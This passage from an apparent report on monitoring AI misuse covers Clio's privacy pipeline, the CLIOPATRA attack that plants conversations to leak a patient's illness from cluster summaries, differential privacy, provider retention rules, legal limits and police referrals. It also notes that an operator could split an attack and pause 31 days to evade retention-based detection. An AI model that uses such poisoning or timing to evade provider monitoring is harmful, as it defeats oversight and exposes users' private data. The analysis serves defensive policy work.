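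5. **Check for private information.** Another model rates each summary from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it could identify nobody), and Clio removes those that are too revealing.
6. **Arrange.** Clio groups the clusters under broader headings so that analysts can browse them.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio sorted 94 percent of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84 percent right. The researchers think the score was lower partly because the model that wrote the test conversations tended to avoid harmful content, which made the data worse. The 84 percent is the more relevant figure for detecting misuse, but sorting conversations into broad subjects is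 much easier than telling whether they belong to one operation.

The researchers also measured how much private information survived each stage. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10 percent contained details that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5 percent after the first summaries, and the researchers found none in the final cluster summaries. The model that did the rating had classified 98 percent of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it could have missed an occasional leak. The test did not include attempts to extract private information.

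Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that generated keywords to manipulate search engines, a second network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that resold access to Claude. None of the search-engine conversations broke the rules on its own. Clio also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, harmless programming questions about networks, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

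For safety investigations, however, Anthropic turned off two of the main protections, the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and let staff trace results to individual accounts. It had to do this to ban anyone. But the leakage results don't apply to these investigations, which are closer to reading a named user's sessions than to studying users in aggregate. Only a few authorised staff could see the results, and they reviewed conversations from suspicious clusters. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster.

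Clio is also poor at finding rare events, such as a single catastrophic request, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

### Attacks on summaries and a mathematical guarantee

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Two groups studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each, and the third studied a similar number of Claude Code sessions. The researchers received only summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes in response.

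Anthropic also warns that the summaries sometimes overstate harm. The instructions slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, and a model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing is wrong. An investigator should treat an alarming cluster title as a reason to look more closely rather than as evidence of misuse.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal private information. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the patient's chat and influence that cluster's summary. In the most favourable setting, this revealed the illness in 65 percent of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers. The attack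 succeeded less often in larger collections of chats.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because outsiders don't know which period a study will cover, and their planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations. The Imperial audit is good evidence that the published summaries were safe, but the auditors worked only from finished results and did not test planted conversations.

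Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer a stronger form of protection called differential privacy. It limits how much one conversation can change what the system publishes:

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ

Here M is the summarising system, x and x′ are two collections of conversations that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, including someone's conversation can raise a result's probability from 10 percent to at most about 16 percent.

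Urania adds random noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts. Each conversation can contribute only a few keywords, and the model that writes the summary receives the keywords rather than the conversations. Its privacy guarantee therefore holds even if that model fails to follow its privacy instructions. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who contributes many.

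Differential privacy is well suited to learning which kinds of misuse are common, but it can't reliably expose a lone attacker because it hides the effect of any single conversation.

### How long providers keep the text

Investigators need the original text for most other tasks, so the provider's retention rules limit what they can find. The table lists the main rules at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies make exceptions where the law requires them to keep data.

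| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Ordinary API use | 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| API use by approved no-retention customers | No text, but safety classifier results | No text in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Material that breaks the rules | Text for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

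Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that Anthropic may keep consumers' chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if they allow training on them. In November 2025, Anthropic's terms for business customers also included the two- and seven-year limits for flagged material. Under a no-retention agreement, Anthropic can still store text when needed to combat misuse. ChatGPT Enterprise customers set their own retention periods, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days of deletion.

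Google's terms in 2025 varied more by product. Its paid Gemini API kept prompts and replies for 55 days to look for abuse. The consumer Gemini app kept chats for 18 months by default. If a human reviewer had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user then deleted it. Some cloud customers could apply for an exemption from abuse logging.

Anthropic has made an exception to its no-retention agreements for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, every customer who has used a Mythos-class model since 9 June 2026 must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days. The company keeps the data to catch attacks that show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, sent in the hope that one works.

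By default, no Anthropic employee can read this retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Eligible customers can receive records of this access and control the encryption keys. When customers use the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the text stays with the cloud company.

OpenAI is trying to detect misuse without letting its staff see customers' text. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its Private Safety Processing system examines related requests automatically while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer can investigate the alert and choose whether to share the text.

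This works well when an honest company has a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker holds the evidence. OpenAI could still restrict the account, but its investigators couldn't read the session to find the victim or work out who was responsible. A customer flagged by mistake would have to give up some privacy to prove the mistake.

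OpenAI also reserves the right to impose two stricter arrangements on particular customers. In one, it keeps encrypted text that staff can't read unless the law requires it. In the other, which it uses to investigate or prevent severe risks, it keeps text that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an innocent company but would also warn a guilty one to move elsewhere.

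### A campaign with a 40-day gap

Suppose an agent maps a hospital's network on 1 March. On 10 April, an agent on another account uses the map to copy patient records. The two accounts share no payment card or address, so only the text of their sessions connects them. If the provider deletes text after 30 days, the first session's text is gone by 31 March, and the provider can't compare it with the second session's.

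The provider also needs time to notice that something is wrong:

retention needed = gap between sessions + delay before anyone investigates

If the hospital reports the theft on 20 April, the provider needs 50 days of text. A service with a million sessions a day would then have to store 50 million sessions instead of 30 million, and almost all of the extra 20 million would belong to innocent users.

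The gap between sessions matters more than the total length of the campaign. If a third session had mentioned the hospital on 20 March, the provider could have linked it to the first session, saved a record of the link, and then connected the April session 21 days later. Providers publish their retention periods, so an operator can prevent such links by pausing for 31 days between sessions.

A provider could instead delete the text and keep something less revealing. The table shows what it could then do in April.

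| What the provider keeps | What it can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score | Notice that both accounts looked mildly suspicious | The target, and any way to check the score |
| A hash of the hospital's web address | Match the same address in April | Any target the agent named differently |
| An embedding of the session | Find sessions with a similar meaning | Certainty, and some of the privacy it hoped to gain |
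| A one-line summary | See that someone scanned a hospital | Exact commands and other evidence |
| Text of flagged sessions only | Compare those sessions in full | The parts that looked harmless |

The last option fails when an operator has split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. Embeddings keep more of the useful information, but they also need protection because researchers have reconstructed much of the wording of short texts from them.

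Hashing protects privacy only partly. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone who steals a list of plain hashes can hash every possible address and look for matches. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash, but it can still test guesses itself, and a court could order it to do so. The provider also has to choose which details to hash before it deletes the text, when it may not yet know which ones will matter.

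Anthropic can keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its scores for up to seven. If a score counts against a user after the text is deleted, neither the user nor Anthropic can check it against the conversation.

### Legal limits on keeping and sharing logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use personal data only on certain legal grounds. The most likely ground for misuse monitoring is legitimate interest. This ground applies when the provider has a lawful purpose, the processing is necessary for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The regulation's introductory text gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests.

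A related rule, data minimisation, limits the data a provider uses to what the purpose requires. If a provider could find resold accounts from payment records alone, it would struggle to justify having staff read the conversations. Health data needs a legal basis beyond legitimate interest. That is awkward for providers, because an agent searching a mailbox may send them medical details that nobody meant to share.

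The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Anthropic's privacy audit used draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, under which data is anonymous only if it does not single out one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about them. A score or hash attached to an account would not qualify, but a summary covering thousands of users might.

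In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the services it covers from voluntarily giving the government the content of communications. A provider may disclose content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, or to protect its own rights or property. Congress wrote the law with email and data storage in mind, and courts have not settled how far it covers conversations with AI.

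The emergency exception fits a threat to kill someone much better than it fits most cyberattacks. An agent that shuts down a hospital's computers could endanger lives, but one that copies a company's designs normally would not. In a case of theft like this, the provider could warn the company, which could then report it to the police with its own evidence. The police could then use a warrant to get the provider's records. They can also require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for the warrant, which matters if the text is about to reach its 30-day retention limit.

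Courts can make developers keep data longer than they promised, for reasons unrelated to misuse. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to save new output ended that September. The order did not affect API customers with no-retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

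### When providers tell the police

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Anthropic submitted 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against hashes of known material. Reports about future violence require far more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a user means what they wrote.

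OpenAI said in 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 led to a dispute about that threshold. The case involved conversations with ChatGPT rather than an agent. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and banned it, but did not tell the police. It later said it had considered a referral but found no credible or imminent plan.

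British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The local school board joined the suit, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that the claims are untested and that no court has applied the duty at issue to an AI company.

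The decision may have looked more reasonable in June 2025 than it does after the shooting. Judging the threshold fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. If there were 1,000 of them, a rule that sent police to the shooter would also have sent them to 1,000 people who were not going to attack. Even with that number, people could disagree about the threshold, since some would accept 1,000 mistaken police visits to prevent a school shooting.

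OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027. These reports would be most useful if they also included how many cases reviewers considered and what the police found.

Anthropic says only that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Markus Brinsa, a consultant, writes that the company voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for reporting. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company is entitled to report a threat against its own staff, but it is then both the possible victim and the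 judge of the threat's seriousness. A published threshold would let outsiders check whether it treats threats against other people the same way.

### How far monitoring should go

Civil-liberties critics object that monitoring treats every user as a suspect. The police normally need a warrant to search someone's papers, but a provider can scan millions of private conversations and voluntarily give the police what it finds. People ask AI about illnesses, legal trouble and political activity, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read the conversation or call the police. An unnecessary police visit can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

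The critics also worry that logs collected to catch hackers could later reach lawyers in unrelated lawsuits, governments that prosecute dissidents, and thieves who break into the provider. Restrictions on staff access protect against curious employees but not against a court order. Users can't easily challenge a score they have never seen, and people whose emails an agent read have no recourse. On this view, storing nothing is the only dependable protection.

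Security teams answer that the victims of misuse have privacy too, including the people whose identity records GTG-20006 stole. The provider may be the only company able to connect that theft to an account. If providers delete all their logs immediately, an operator who splits up an attack can repeat it without anyone noticing the pattern.

Deleting logs may also lead to worse treatment of innocent users. A provider that can't investigate misuse afterward has to block more security and biology work in advance, or demand identity documents from more people. It also can't check a mistaken ban against the original conversation. Critics most fear staff reading conversations, but this affects a small minority of users. For most, monitoring means that software computes a score nobody looks at.

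Both arguments are strong, and they support different rules for different data. Automated scoring has the strongest case because it can stop an attack in progress without storing the text or showing it to anyone. The case for keeping everyone's text for months is much weaker without evidence that investigators need it. A provider could supply that evidence by publishing how many confirmed cases depended on text more than 7, 30 or 90 days old, and how many innocent customers' sessions its staff read in the process. Anthropic's regular transparency figures cover bans, appeals and child-safety reports, but not these numbers.
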